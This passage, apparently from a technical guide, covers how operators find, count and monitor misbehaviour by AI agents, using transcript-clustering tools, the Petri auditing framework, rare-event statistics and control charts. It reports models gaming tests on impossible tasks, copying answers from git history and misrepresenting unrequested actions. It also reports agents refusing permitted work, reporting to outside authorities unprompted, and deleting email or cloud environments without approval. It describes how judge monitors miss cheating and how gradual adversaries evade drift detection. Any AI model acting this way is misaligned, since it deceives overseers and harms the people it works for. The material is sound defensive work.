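| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

All these scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests a test of 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from solving eight tasks to three, while each of the others solved two fewer. A drop of two could partly be chance. The evidence against MiniMax-M2.5 is much stronger because its drop was larger, reviewers could see the copying in its transcripts, and its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds once it could no longer copy.

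Zhong and colleagues also checked whether Hodoscope would expose two known problems. The first evaluation of the model iQuest-Coder-V1 used an outdated version of SWE-bench that left later fixes in the git history. Comparing about 4,000 of its actions with about 8,000 by four other models revealed a cluster of `git log` commands, although these made up only 2% of iQuest's actions.

The other was ImpossibleBench, which gives agents coding tasks that nobody can solve honestly, so passing requires reward hacking. Comparing GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the original, solvable ones revealed that the agent changed tests, added code for special cases, and stored hidden information so that a program would give different answers when a test called it twice. The reviewers needed to open only 12 actions to see all of these tricks.

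Each of the three investigations took less than ten minutes of human reading. But Zhong and Raghunathan had helped create ImpossibleBench, so they already knew what cheating on it looked like. The Commit0 result is better evidence that the method can help people find something new.

To measure the saving in effort, they counted how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first clear case of misbehaviour. The table gives averages over ten repetitions, each using a random half of the actions.

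| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Hodoscope with older, weaker models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the effort by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with reading at random. Comparing groups made a large difference on only one of the three benchmarks. On the other two, the git commands formed such a tight cluster that it worked almost as well to start with the densest parts of the model's own map. An operator with no comparison group can therefore do better than reading at random, though the 62 for ImpossibleBench suggests that this won't always work.

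These numbers make the job look easier than it is. A fixed rule counted the problem as found when the reviewer reached, for example, any `git log` command in the iQuest transcripts. A real reviewer might dismiss that command as routine, as the AI judge did. Zhong and colleagues also measured the effort within the group they knew contained the problem. Somebody starting from scratch with 15 models would have to check each one, although reading the top four actions for each would still mean only 60 in total.

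### What Hodoscope can miss

The subtraction hides any behaviour that all the groups share. A habit that a new model shares with its predecessor won't stand out when an operator compares the two models, but it may stand out when the operator compares two kinds of task, so it makes sense to try several comparison groups. Even then, a behaviour that occurs in only one run may not form a visible cluster in any of them.

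Because the summaries leave out file names, an agent that reads its own settings and one that reads another customer's settings may get almost identical summaries. The original commands remain available, but a reviewer has to open the right one to see the difference. Hodoscope also maps each action separately. Reading a customer list, compressing a file and uploading a file can each look normal, and the map doesn't show that one agent did all three in a row.

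Many distinctive clusters are also harmless. One model may prefer a different way of debugging, or a new set of tasks may need a tool that the old ones did not. Zhong and colleagues chose not to have the software label clusters as good or bad, because what counts as misbehaviour depends on the setting. A person must still judge the clusters, and must know the work well enough to tell a strange shortcut from a clever one.

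Once people recognise a behaviour, they can add it to a list for automated searches. Zhong and colleagues tried this by adding six examples from ImpossibleBench to the instructions of AI judges that were looking for cheating. They measured the chance that a judge would rate a randomly chosen cheating transcript as more suspicious than an honest one. This chance rose from 62% to 68% for GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, but fell from 97% to 93% for GPT-5.4-mini, a much stronger one.

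The stronger judge's loss was worse in practice than those figures suggest. At a threshold where 5% of honest transcripts caused false alarms, it caught 86% of the cheating without the examples but only 58% with them. Zhong and colleagues think the examples may have led it to focus on those particular tricks. They did not test other sets of examples, so the effect may not be general, but operators should measure a judge again whenever they add to its list.

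### Tools that start from a question

Two widely used tools help people who already know roughly what they want to find. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, turns a question in ordinary language into a detailed rubric, finds matching transcripts and counts them. Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built with the nonprofit Meridian Labs, accepts transcripts from many common logging systems. Its users write scanners that either search for fixed text or use a language model to answer a question about a transcript. One of UK AISI's example questions is whether a badly configured environment prevented the agent from finishing its task.

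*Holistic Agent Leaderboard (2025)* used Docent to search 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks for six subjects chosen in advance, including tool use, obstacles in the environment and attempts to game the benchmark. The researchers began with simple questions about each subject and refined them, usually until the rubric was a complete decision tree. The rubrics let them compare, for example, how often agents succeeded with and without checking their own work. They would have found a behaviour outside the six subjects only by accident.

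The wording of a search can also make it miss most of what it is meant to find. Dubois and colleagues investigated why a model had done unexpectedly badly on hacking challenges. In some low-scoring transcripts, they saw the agent decline important steps, often describing them as "too dangerous". To find more cases, they wrote an Inspect Scout scanner that looked for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few refusals but missed clear ones that were worded differently, especially from different generations of models. They then wrote a scanner that used a language model to sort whole transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.

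In that case the useful question came from reading transcripts before writing any scanner. Dubois and colleagues recommend this order, and they suggest also asking a language model open questions, such as what changed across all transcripts after a certain date. They recommend making a scanner cite the passage behind each claim, because scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the transcripts. People should also read some of the transcripts that the scanner did not flag, because any cases it missed will be among them.

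More recent methods use a model to draw up the categories from the transcripts. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), a judge model describes each run under six headings, such as planning and checking. Software groups similar descriptions, and the judge names each group. *TraceDance* (2026) applies a similar idea to 20,000 sessions from two agent harnesses, Claude Code and OpenClaw. One model picks out possibly undesirable behaviour, and a stronger one groups the findings. People then choose behaviours that recur and that software can locate in the records. The catalogue has 28 entries, including repeating a failed command unchanged and claiming that tests passed without running them.

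These catalogues can contain behaviours that no expert would have thought to list. But the *TraceDance* method still relies on a model to judge what might be undesirable, so it could miss a `git log` command for the same reason that Claude Opus 4.6 did. It also excludes one-off surprises, because it selects only recurring behaviours. A catalogue made this way suits an operator who wants to know an agent's common faults, while Hodoscope is better for finding behaviour peculiar to a new agent.

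### Probing a model before release

All of these searches rely on transcripts, so they can find only behaviour that has already occurred. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool that tries to provoke unexpected behaviour in simulated situations. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of something to try. A model called the auditor then invents the surrounding details and talks to the model under test, playing the user and simulating the tools. If an approach fails, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A third model, the judge, scores the conversation on 36 scales so that researchers can decide which transcripts to read.

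Some seeds describe an elaborate scenario in which, for example, a hospital's AI system could switch off the monitoring of its own decisions. Others are much more open, such as one that tells the auditor to communicate only with up and down arrows and get the model to misbehave. Similarly, several of the scales name a specific behaviour, such as deceiving the user, but "needs attention" can cover things that nobody listed.

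In its first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Several models tried to report wrongdoing by the fictional organisations they worked for, sometimes to outside authorities. They occasionally did so even when the supposed offence was explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy or releasing clean water into the ocean. Anthropic concluded that the models were partly responding to a familiar story pattern, in which a secret memo usually means that somebody is guilty. A test with only real crimes would not have revealed this, because reporting them could have looked like good judgement.

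Anthropic lists four limitations of Petri. People have to supply most of the ideas, because the models Anthropic tried were poor at inventing realistic scenarios. The auditor may also struggle to simulate the results of complicated software or large calculations. The judges are inconsistent. GPT-5, for instance, rated OpenAI's own models as less misaligned than other judges did. Finally, a model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. The simulated users gave it clues by using the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in real chats and asking nearly six times as many questions per message.

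Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tried to deal with the last problem. It added a model that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten. Staff also rewrote the existing seeds. Together, the two changes led to a median reduction of 47.3% in the rate at which Claude models remarked that they were being tested. But a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic had no firm evidence on how much this unspoken suspicion had fallen.

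The new version also had 70 more seeds, including some about several agents colluding. One pattern found by reading the transcripts was that Grok 4, a model from xAI, would do something nobody had asked for, then misrepresent what it had done when the user asked about it. Grok 4 did this more often than any other model in the trial. Separate scores for initiative and deception would not by themselves have shown that the deception followed the unrequested action.

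To make the scenarios more realistic, staff had surrounded the opportunities for misconduct with ordinary material and placed them later in the conversation. As a result, some models didn't notice them. Scores for unrequested action fell for several models, and Anthropic's reading of the transcripts suggested that these missed opportunities were a likely reason. A lower score can therefore mean that the model had fewer chances to misbehave, so an operator should check that it reached the point where it could.

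Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that a third version of Petri was released in May 2026. It separates the auditor from the model under test so that users can adapt each one. Anthropic describes an addition called Dish, which runs tests with a model's real system prompt and harness. Another tool, Bloom, examines one chosen behaviour in more depth, so it is useful after Petri's tests have pointed to one. Anthropic transferred Petri to Meridian Labs to make it independent of any AI developer.

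Even with the right prompt and harness, Petri's auditor has to invent much of the rest of the scenario, and its conversations can't contain a flaw in the operator's own systems that nobody knows about. The archive of answers in Commit0 was such a flaw. Petri is better at exploring how a model reacts to situations that people can describe.

### Choosing by budget and access

The choice of method depends largely on whether an operator has transcripts, has something to compare them with, and can run the model freely.

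1. **Read some transcripts, whatever the budget.** Take a few at random and a few that look odd. Dubois and colleagues suggest successful runs with suspiciously few steps, runs that nearly reached a limit, and tasks on which repeated attempts had very different scores. Counting messages, errors and tool calls costs almost nothing. It also needs no outside model, which is useful if a contract forbids sending transcripts to one.

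2. **With two or more groups of transcripts, use Hodoscope next.** Zhong and colleagues spent about $35 on 11,855 actions, which works out at roughly $3,000 per million. Weaker models did about as well in their tests and would cost less. If that is still too much, process a random sample of whole runs from each group. A developer can compare a new model with the previous one before release, while a customer may have to wait until the provider offers both.

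3. **With only one group, look at its densest clusters or have a model group the runs by description.** This will show what the agent habitually does, but a reviewer will have less help in deciding which habits are unusual. The operator should save these transcripts as a comparison group for the next version.

4. **If the model isn't in use yet but the operator can query it, use Petri.** Running the 181 seeds of the second version once each, with one auditor and one judge, is enough for a first look. The best use of staff time is writing seeds about the operator's own work, with its real prompt and harness where possible. A judge from a different developer than the model under test reduces the risk of favouritism.

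5. **When a person confirms a finding, turn it into a question for Docent or Inspect Scout.** Run it on all the transcripts available, including old ones, and read a sample of those it does not flag. If money is short, start with a cheap text search for commands that appear in every known case, and keep the language model for cases where wording varies.

6. **Reserve some reading time for random transcripts that no tool has flagged.** An hour a week may be all that a small team can afford. Those transcripts offer the best chance of noticing a behaviour that every comparison group shares and that AI judges consider routine.

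## Measuring rare behaviour and spotting a change in its rate

Once someone has confirmed and named a behaviour, an operator can count how often it happens. If it occurs in one run in ten, reading a hundred transcripts gives a fair estimate. Many behaviours that worry people are far rarer, and a test of ordinary size will usually contain no examples of them.

Suppose that each run has the same small probability *p* of showing the behaviour, and that runs don't affect one another. A single run is free of the behaviour with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* runs are all free of it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one case is whatever remains:

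P(at least one case) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a behaviour occurs in 1 run in 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs has a 9.5% chance of showing it. But a million runs after release would contain about 100 cases.

| True rate | Chance of a case in 1,000 test runs | Chance of a case in 10,000 test runs | Expected cases in a million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 100 |
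| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1 |

Testers often make the problem worse by asking each question only once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When the models answered each request once, choosing the most probable token at each step, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%, so the first test had hidden both the risk and the difference between the models. Repetition on this scale is possible in deployment because 10,000 different users might make the same request.

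### What a clean test rules out

A test with no cases is still informative, because it would be a surprising result if the behaviour were common. To find out how common the behaviour could be, we look for the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

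*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a behaviour never appears in *n* test runs, 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on its rate, because any higher rate would have produced at least one case in more than 95% of such tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs the bound is 3 in 1,000, so a million runs could still produce 3,000 cases. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean runs. If the behaviour appears once in the test, the bound is about 4.7/*n*, and if it appears twice, the bound is about 6.3/*n*.

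The rule assumes that the monitor catches every case. If it catches only 58%, as one AI judge did in the Hodoscope experiments, the bound rises to about 5.2/*n*. The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose 100 customers make ten runs each, and the behaviour depends entirely on how each customer has set up the agent's tools. The operator then has closer to 100 independent observations than 1,000, and the bound is closer to 3% than 0.3%.

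### Sizing the steps of a staged release

In a staged release, the operator gives a system to a small share of users first and widens access as runs without the behaviour accumulate. After *N* such runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/*N* on the behaviour's rate. At that rate, the operator should expect 3*M*/*N* cases in a next stage of *M* runs. An operator that could cope with *k* cases should therefore limit the next stage to *kN*/3 runs.

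| Cases the operator could cope with in one stage | Next stage after 1,000 clean runs | Clean stages needed to reach a million runs in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 runs | 25 |
| 3 | 1,000 runs | 10 |
| 30 | 10,000 runs | 3 |

A coding agent might reasonably be scaled up to a million runs in three steps, because thirty edited tests that a reviewer will catch are only a nuisance. For an agent that can send payments, even the top row may be too permissive.

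Applying the rule at every stage doesn't weaken it, as long as the true rate stays the same. The bound can be too low at some stage only if every run up to the first such stage was clean, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

The early users should be a random sample of the eventual ones, because staff and volunteers tend to give an agent different work and forgive more of its mistakes. Each stage should also last long enough for slow effects to appear. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that an agent that retains information changes from one week to the next, even when nobody has declared a change to it. They treat deployment as a decision that people must keep renewing, with stated conditions under which old test evidence expires. A new model version is an obvious condition, and the operator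 should then start counting clean runs again from zero.

Counting becomes too slow when the behaviour is very rare. An operator doing 1,000 runs a day would need more than eight years of runs without the behaviour to bring the upper bound on its rate down to 1 in a million.

### Extrapolating from small tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a small test to predict how a model would respond to a much larger set of questions. Recording only whether the model passed or failed each question loses information, because a model that usually refuses a question may occasionally comply. They call the fraction of attempts on which it complies the question's elicitation probability, which is 0.2% if the model complies twice in 1,000 attempts. A model can refuse every question in the small test but come close to complying with some, and those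 near-failures help to predict its responses to the larger set.

Their method has five steps:

1. Draw perhaps 1,000 questions from the same source as the questions expected after release.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability of each one.
3. Keep the ten highest, and convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*).
4. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of questions that reach them.
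5. Extend the line to questions too rare to appear in the test.

If ψ(*n*) is the score that only one question in *n* reaches, the line is

log(1/*n*) = *a* × ψ(*n*) + *b*

and the test supplies *a* and *b*. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly broad conditions, the largest values approach one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assumed the one called a Gumbel distribution, which gives a straight line on these axes.

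Suppose the worst 1 in 100 test questions have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10^6, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have at least 1 in 10^4. The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds. We should expect the worst of 10,000 questions to have a probability of about 1 in 10^2.67, or 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 to have about 1 in 10^1.78, or 1 in 60. In this made-up case, we would expect a larger set of questions to include one that makes the model misbehave quite often, even though it almost never misbehaved in the test.

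Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for harmful information about 19 chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 machine-written questions for each. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability that any one question in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit harmful information. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000.

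The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. In absolute terms, the average error was still under two percentage points because most of the probabilities were so small, but an operator with a billion questions to answer can't ignore small probabilities. Underestimates are the more dangerous errors, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

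They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in a whole deployment. That chance can be high even when no single question is especially risky. If 100,000 questions each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

### When the extrapolation fails

The method assumes that test questions and real questions come from the same source. Attackers change their questions when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a product, so the assumption becomes less accurate over time. Jones and colleagues did not test the method under these changes.

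A small sample may also miss the inputs that produce the behaviour. Suppose an agent edits tests only when a task is impossible, and one task in 5,000 is impossible. A sample of 1,000 tasks will probably contain no impossible ones. The ten highest elicitation probabilities would then all come from solvable tasks, and a line fitted to them would not predict how often the agent edits tests.

Forecasting rare behaviour also has practical limits. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model could express the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing the key information, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst question would elicit that information in more than half of attempts. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because checking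 a forecast for a billion questions would have taken too much computation. Testing agents is harder still, because running each of 1,000 tasks 100 times means 100,000 runs, some of which may last hours.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by drawing them from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If one in ten of the copy's answers is harmful, and each of those is 1,000 times less probable under the original, the original's rate is about 1 in 10,000. Their estimates took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original, and 500 were enough to measure rates of around 1 in 10,000. But the method requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a customer renting a closed model doesn't have. They also tried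 it only on single questions to models that do not reason before answering.

The same experiments showed that a forecast based on fixed questions can badly underestimate risk, because rewording a question can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully was less than 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with one of the new wordings.

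Other researchers are working on rarer events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, a 1 in a million event could be split into three successive steps, each with a probability of 1 in 100. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no second model. While the model being tested writes many answers, software uses signals from inside it to find the partial answers most likely to end in the rare event, and allocates more of the remaining samples to those. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics, but according to Angell and colleagues, its experiments measured the readability of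 text from a model trained on simple stories. All these methods estimate the rate of an event that somebody has already defined.

### Forecasts checked against real use

The best evidence on forecasting comes from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates observed after release. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies was the forecast. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

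Across 60 forecasts for three of the models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. Among behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. For those behaviours that OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts also covers, forecasts from simulated conversations got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for forecasts from the difficult prompts.

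The forecasts were not clearly more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, simulation predicted the rate better than the previous model's rate did in only 11 of 20 categories, and it was no better on average by the measure chosen in advance. It was more useful for the categories whose rates changed by at least half, where it was more accurate in 8 of 11, but an operator cannot know beforehand which categories those will be.

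The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service. If the simulation had matched the service perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Developers can fix such mismatches, but a forecast can still fail because of software that nobody thought to reproduce.

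Outsiders can do a weaker version of this with public data. Using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, Williams and colleagues were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Agents that use many tools also need a simulated environment. Williams and colleagues built one for coding agents, using a language model to make up the tools' responses. When a judge had to pick the real run from a pair, it at first chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

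A million simulated conversations have only a 9.5% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the resulting bias, but they have not yet tried this.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

After release, an operator needs to know when the rate of a behaviour has changed. A control chart plots a measured quantity over time, with limits that show when it has probably changed. The original version, which the engineer Walter Shewhart devised for factories, sets these limits three standard deviations above and below the average from a period of normal operation. A point outside the limits raises an alarm.

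Suppose an operator's monitoring software flags an average of two edited tests a day. If flags arrive independently, the daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average, here 1.41. A control chart with an upper limit three standard deviations above the average, at 6.24, raises an alarm only on a day with seven or more flags. It catches sudden jumps well. But if the rate doubles to four a day, most days will still fall below the limit, and the chart will miss the run of slightly high counts because it compares each day with the limit separately.

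A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, fixes this by adding up small excesses. Each day the operator adds the new count to a running score and subtracts a reference value. If the score falls below zero, it goes back to zero:

new score = max(0, old score + today's count − reference value)

The reference value lies between the normal rate and the suspected higher one. For counts of this kind, the best choice for detecting a rise from 2 to 4 is (4 − 2) / ln(4/2) = 2.89. A daily count above this value is more likely at a rate of 4 than at a rate of 2, and a count below it is less likely. With an alarm level of 5, five days might look like this.

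| Day | Flags | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 2.89 = −0.89 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 2.89 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.11 + 5 − 2.89 | 2.22 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.22 + 4 − 2.89 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 6 | 3.33 + 6 − 2.89 | 6.44 (alarm) |

No day's count exceeded the three-sigma limit of 6.24, so the three-sigma chart would not have raised an alarm. Because the suspected rate is twice the normal one, a score of 5 means that the counts since the last reset are 2⁵ = 32 times as probable at four flags a day as at two. On day five this ratio was nearly 90.

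### False alarms and delay

With any chart, reducing false alarms means taking longer to detect a real change. The table below gives averages for the two charts, calculated from the Poisson distribution with the cumulative sum starting at zero.

| | Daily limit of 6.24 | Cumulative sum, alarm level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time between false alarms if the rate stays at 2 | about 7 months | about 6 months |
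| Delay in detecting a rise to 4 | 9 days | 5 days |

Raising the alarm level by one point roughly doubles the time between false alarms and adds about a day to the delay. The right setting depends on how much harm a day's delay would do and how long an investigation takes. False alarms also add up across charts, so an operator running 50 charts at this setting will get about two a week, and its staff may start to ignore the alarms.

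The baseline is uncertain because thirty days at two flags a day gives only 60 flags, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1.5 to 2.5 a day. If the true rate is 2.5, the cumulative sum will raise false alarms less than six weeks apart on average.

Several ordinary events can also look like a change in behaviour. If the number of runs doubles, so will the number of flags, and the operator should scale the reference value to match. If an agent retries one impossible task five times, it may produce five flags for one event. A new version of the AI judge can change the count while the agent stays the same, so it's best to run the old and new judges side by side for a while. For behaviour so rare that most days have no flags, it's better to plot the number of runs between cases than a daily count.

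### When the normal rate drifts

These charts assume that normal behaviour stays constant, which is often untrue. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour within single ChatGPT deployments and found that the rate of a typical category varied more during one deployment than between one model and the next. OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings during these deployments, so the researchers could not tell how much of the variation came from users.

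Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, deal with groups of agents that learn from one another and therefore drift. They needed a way to turn a group's behaviour into one number that a chart could track:

1. At each point in time, ask every agent the same questions and convert the answers into embeddings.
2. Average the embeddings of each agent's repeated answers to a question, and measure how far apart any two agents are, including the same agent at two different times.
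3. Place all the agents on a map so that those with similar answers are close together.
4. Compare the group's arrangement on the map at different times, and use the differences to give each moment a single position on a line.

The chart then plots that position over time. It shows that the group has changed, but not which agent was responsible.

In one simulation, five agents based on GPT-4o-mini answered 50 questions and asked one another for information. The right answers to ten of the questions kept changing. Agents that held on to the first answer they heard soon became stable, but their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, no better than chance. Agents that favoured recent information did much better on those questions but never became stable. Drift can therefore be a sign that agents are working properly when the right answers change over time.

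It also made the fixed chart unreliable. Helm and colleagues set its limits using steps 100 to 300 of the simulation. The group later drifted below the lower limit, which set off repeated false alarms. When they recalculated the limits at every step from the previous 200 steps, most of the false alarms stopped.

One agent was then made to give the others a false answer. When it switched abruptly, it set off several alarms in a row. When it changed gradually, the limits moved with the group, and the plot stayed mostly inside them. The other agents' accuracy fell slowly in the gradual case and ended up lower than after the abrupt switch.

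The same thing can happen without a bad actor. Suppose an agent's accumulating notes make it edit tests a little more often each week, so that the expected number of flags per day rises steadily from two to four over 100 days, or by 0.02 a day. A baseline averaged over the previous 30 days lags about 15 days behind, so today's expected count is only about 0.3 above it. A chart built to detect a jump of two flags has little chance of picking up a gap that small, even though the rate doubles over the 100 days.

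Helm and colleagues show that cumulative sums have the same problem. A baseline drawn from recent data eventually catches up, and the excess stops accumulating. With a fixed baseline, harmless drift accumulates too, and the false alarms return. They conjecture that no monitoring method can both tolerate all legitimate learning and catch every slow adversary. Their proof covers only adapting charts and assumes that normal readings are independent, which they concede was not true in their simulation. They also built the map from the whole simulation, so anyone using it live would have to fix its layout in advance.

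In simulations of up to 100,000 agents that followed a simple rule instead of using a language model, a small minority could spread a false answer to more than half of the others without raising the alarm rate. The alarm rate rose modestly in some other configurations. Real networks of agents may behave differently.

It makes sense for an operator to keep two baselines: an adapting one to catch sudden changes, and a frozen one to show how far the system has moved since someone last examined it. Measurements will often fall outside the frozen baseline's limits, so this should prompt a scheduled review rather than an emergency response. Reviewers then decide whether the accumulated change is acceptable and, if it is, set a new frozen baseline and record why.

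Some checks need no baseline from the agents' past. Helm and colleagues knew the right answers in the simulation, so they could measure the agents' accuracy, which clearly showed the slow decline. An operator can include a few tasks with known answers in the regular work and plot the failures. The operator can also keep a copy of the agent with its memory as it was at launch, and give the copy and the current agent the same tasks every month.

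### Warnings borrowed from ecology

Ecologists have looked for signs that a lake or a population is approaching a tipping point, beyond which it shifts abruptly to another state. Two of the best-known signs are slower recovery from small disturbances and rising variance. Both follow from a simple model:

next deviation = φ × current deviation + random noise

Here φ is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step. A system returns to normal almost at once when φ is near zero and is close to becoming unstable when φ is near 1. The variance of the deviations is the variance of the noise divided by 1 − φ².

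| φ | Steps for a disturbance to halve | Variance, as a multiple of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3 |

As φ rises, recovery slows and the same random shocks add up to larger swings. Ecologists have seen both signs before some collapses in laboratories and lakes, but not before all of them.

Nobody appears to have shown that early-warning signals are reliable in deployed language-model agents, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The theory applies to systems that move gradually towards a tipping point, but a new model version or a changed permission can alter behaviour suddenly, with no gradual change beforehand to observe. The signals are also hard to apply to threshold cascades like Granovetter's, because a group that has not yet started acting has no fluctuations to measure.

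Variance can also rise for harmless reasons. In the simulation by Helm and colleagues, the agents that kept learning varied more than those that had stopped, and gave better answers. Measuring variance reliably also requires a long record under steady conditions, which few operators have because they often change prompts, tools and models.

Slower recovery from disturbances may warn of a sudden change in behaviour, most plausibly in groups of agents that share files or settle on common habits, since each agent's behaviour feeds back into the others'. An operator could test this with little effort by using disturbances that happen anyway, such as tool outages, and recording how long the agents' error rate takes to return to normal after each one. If recovery took two hours in March, three in April and seven in May, the operator would have a reason to read some transcripts. To show that slower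 recovery predicts sudden changes, the operator would also need records from many periods that did not end in one, and would have to check that recovery slowed less often in those periods.

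## Judging an odd observation and acting before its cause is known

A control chart can show that an agent is editing tests more often, and a reviewer can find a transcript unlike any other, but neither observation identifies the cause. Many odd observations have ordinary causes, so it makes sense to rule those out first, although the agent may keep doing damage while people investigate. An operator therefore needs a quick way to narrow down the possible causes, and rules for acting before the cause is known.

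### Six explanations to check in order

The order below starts with the checks that take the least effort. It also avoids wasted work, since nobody needs to investigate why an agent deleted a file if the file is still there.

| | Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faulty measurement | Look for the event in the original transcript and in a record made by other software | Only one of the instruments shows it |
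| 2 | A person directing the agent | Trace the action back through messages, scripts, logins and settings | Somebody asked for it |
| 3 | Hostile input | Repeat the task without the suspicious email, file or web page | The behaviour stops |
| 4 | Ambiguous instructions | State the limit explicitly, confirm that it reached the model, and repeat the task | The behaviour stops |
| 5 | Known behaviour in a new place | Search incident reports and old transcripts for the same action | Other agents did it in similar circumstances |
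| 6 | New behaviour | Predict which fresh runs will show it, then check | The prediction holds, and the other explanations don't fit |

An agent that appears to act alone may be following orders. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* describes cyber operations run by actors ranging from state services to lone individuals, with agents carrying out or coordinating most of the work. A transcript that starts halfway through such an operation might not include the orders.

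The test for ambiguous instructions has two parts because a clear instruction can get lost. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes a researcher at Meta who gave an agent, OpenClaw, access to her email. She told it to suggest what to delete but to take no action until she said so. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and it began deleting messages in bulk. The fault was in the harness, so rewording the request would not have fixed it.

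Huang argues more generally that people authorise a task, while the agent chooses the individual operations and the harm shows up in the overall outcome. Amazon's engineers let a coding tool help with their work, and the tool chose to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. Nobody had forbidden or approved that step. To test for ambiguity, an operator can show the original instructions to a few colleagues who don't know what happened and ask whether the instructions permit the action. If the colleagues disagree with one another, the instructions are probably part of the cause.

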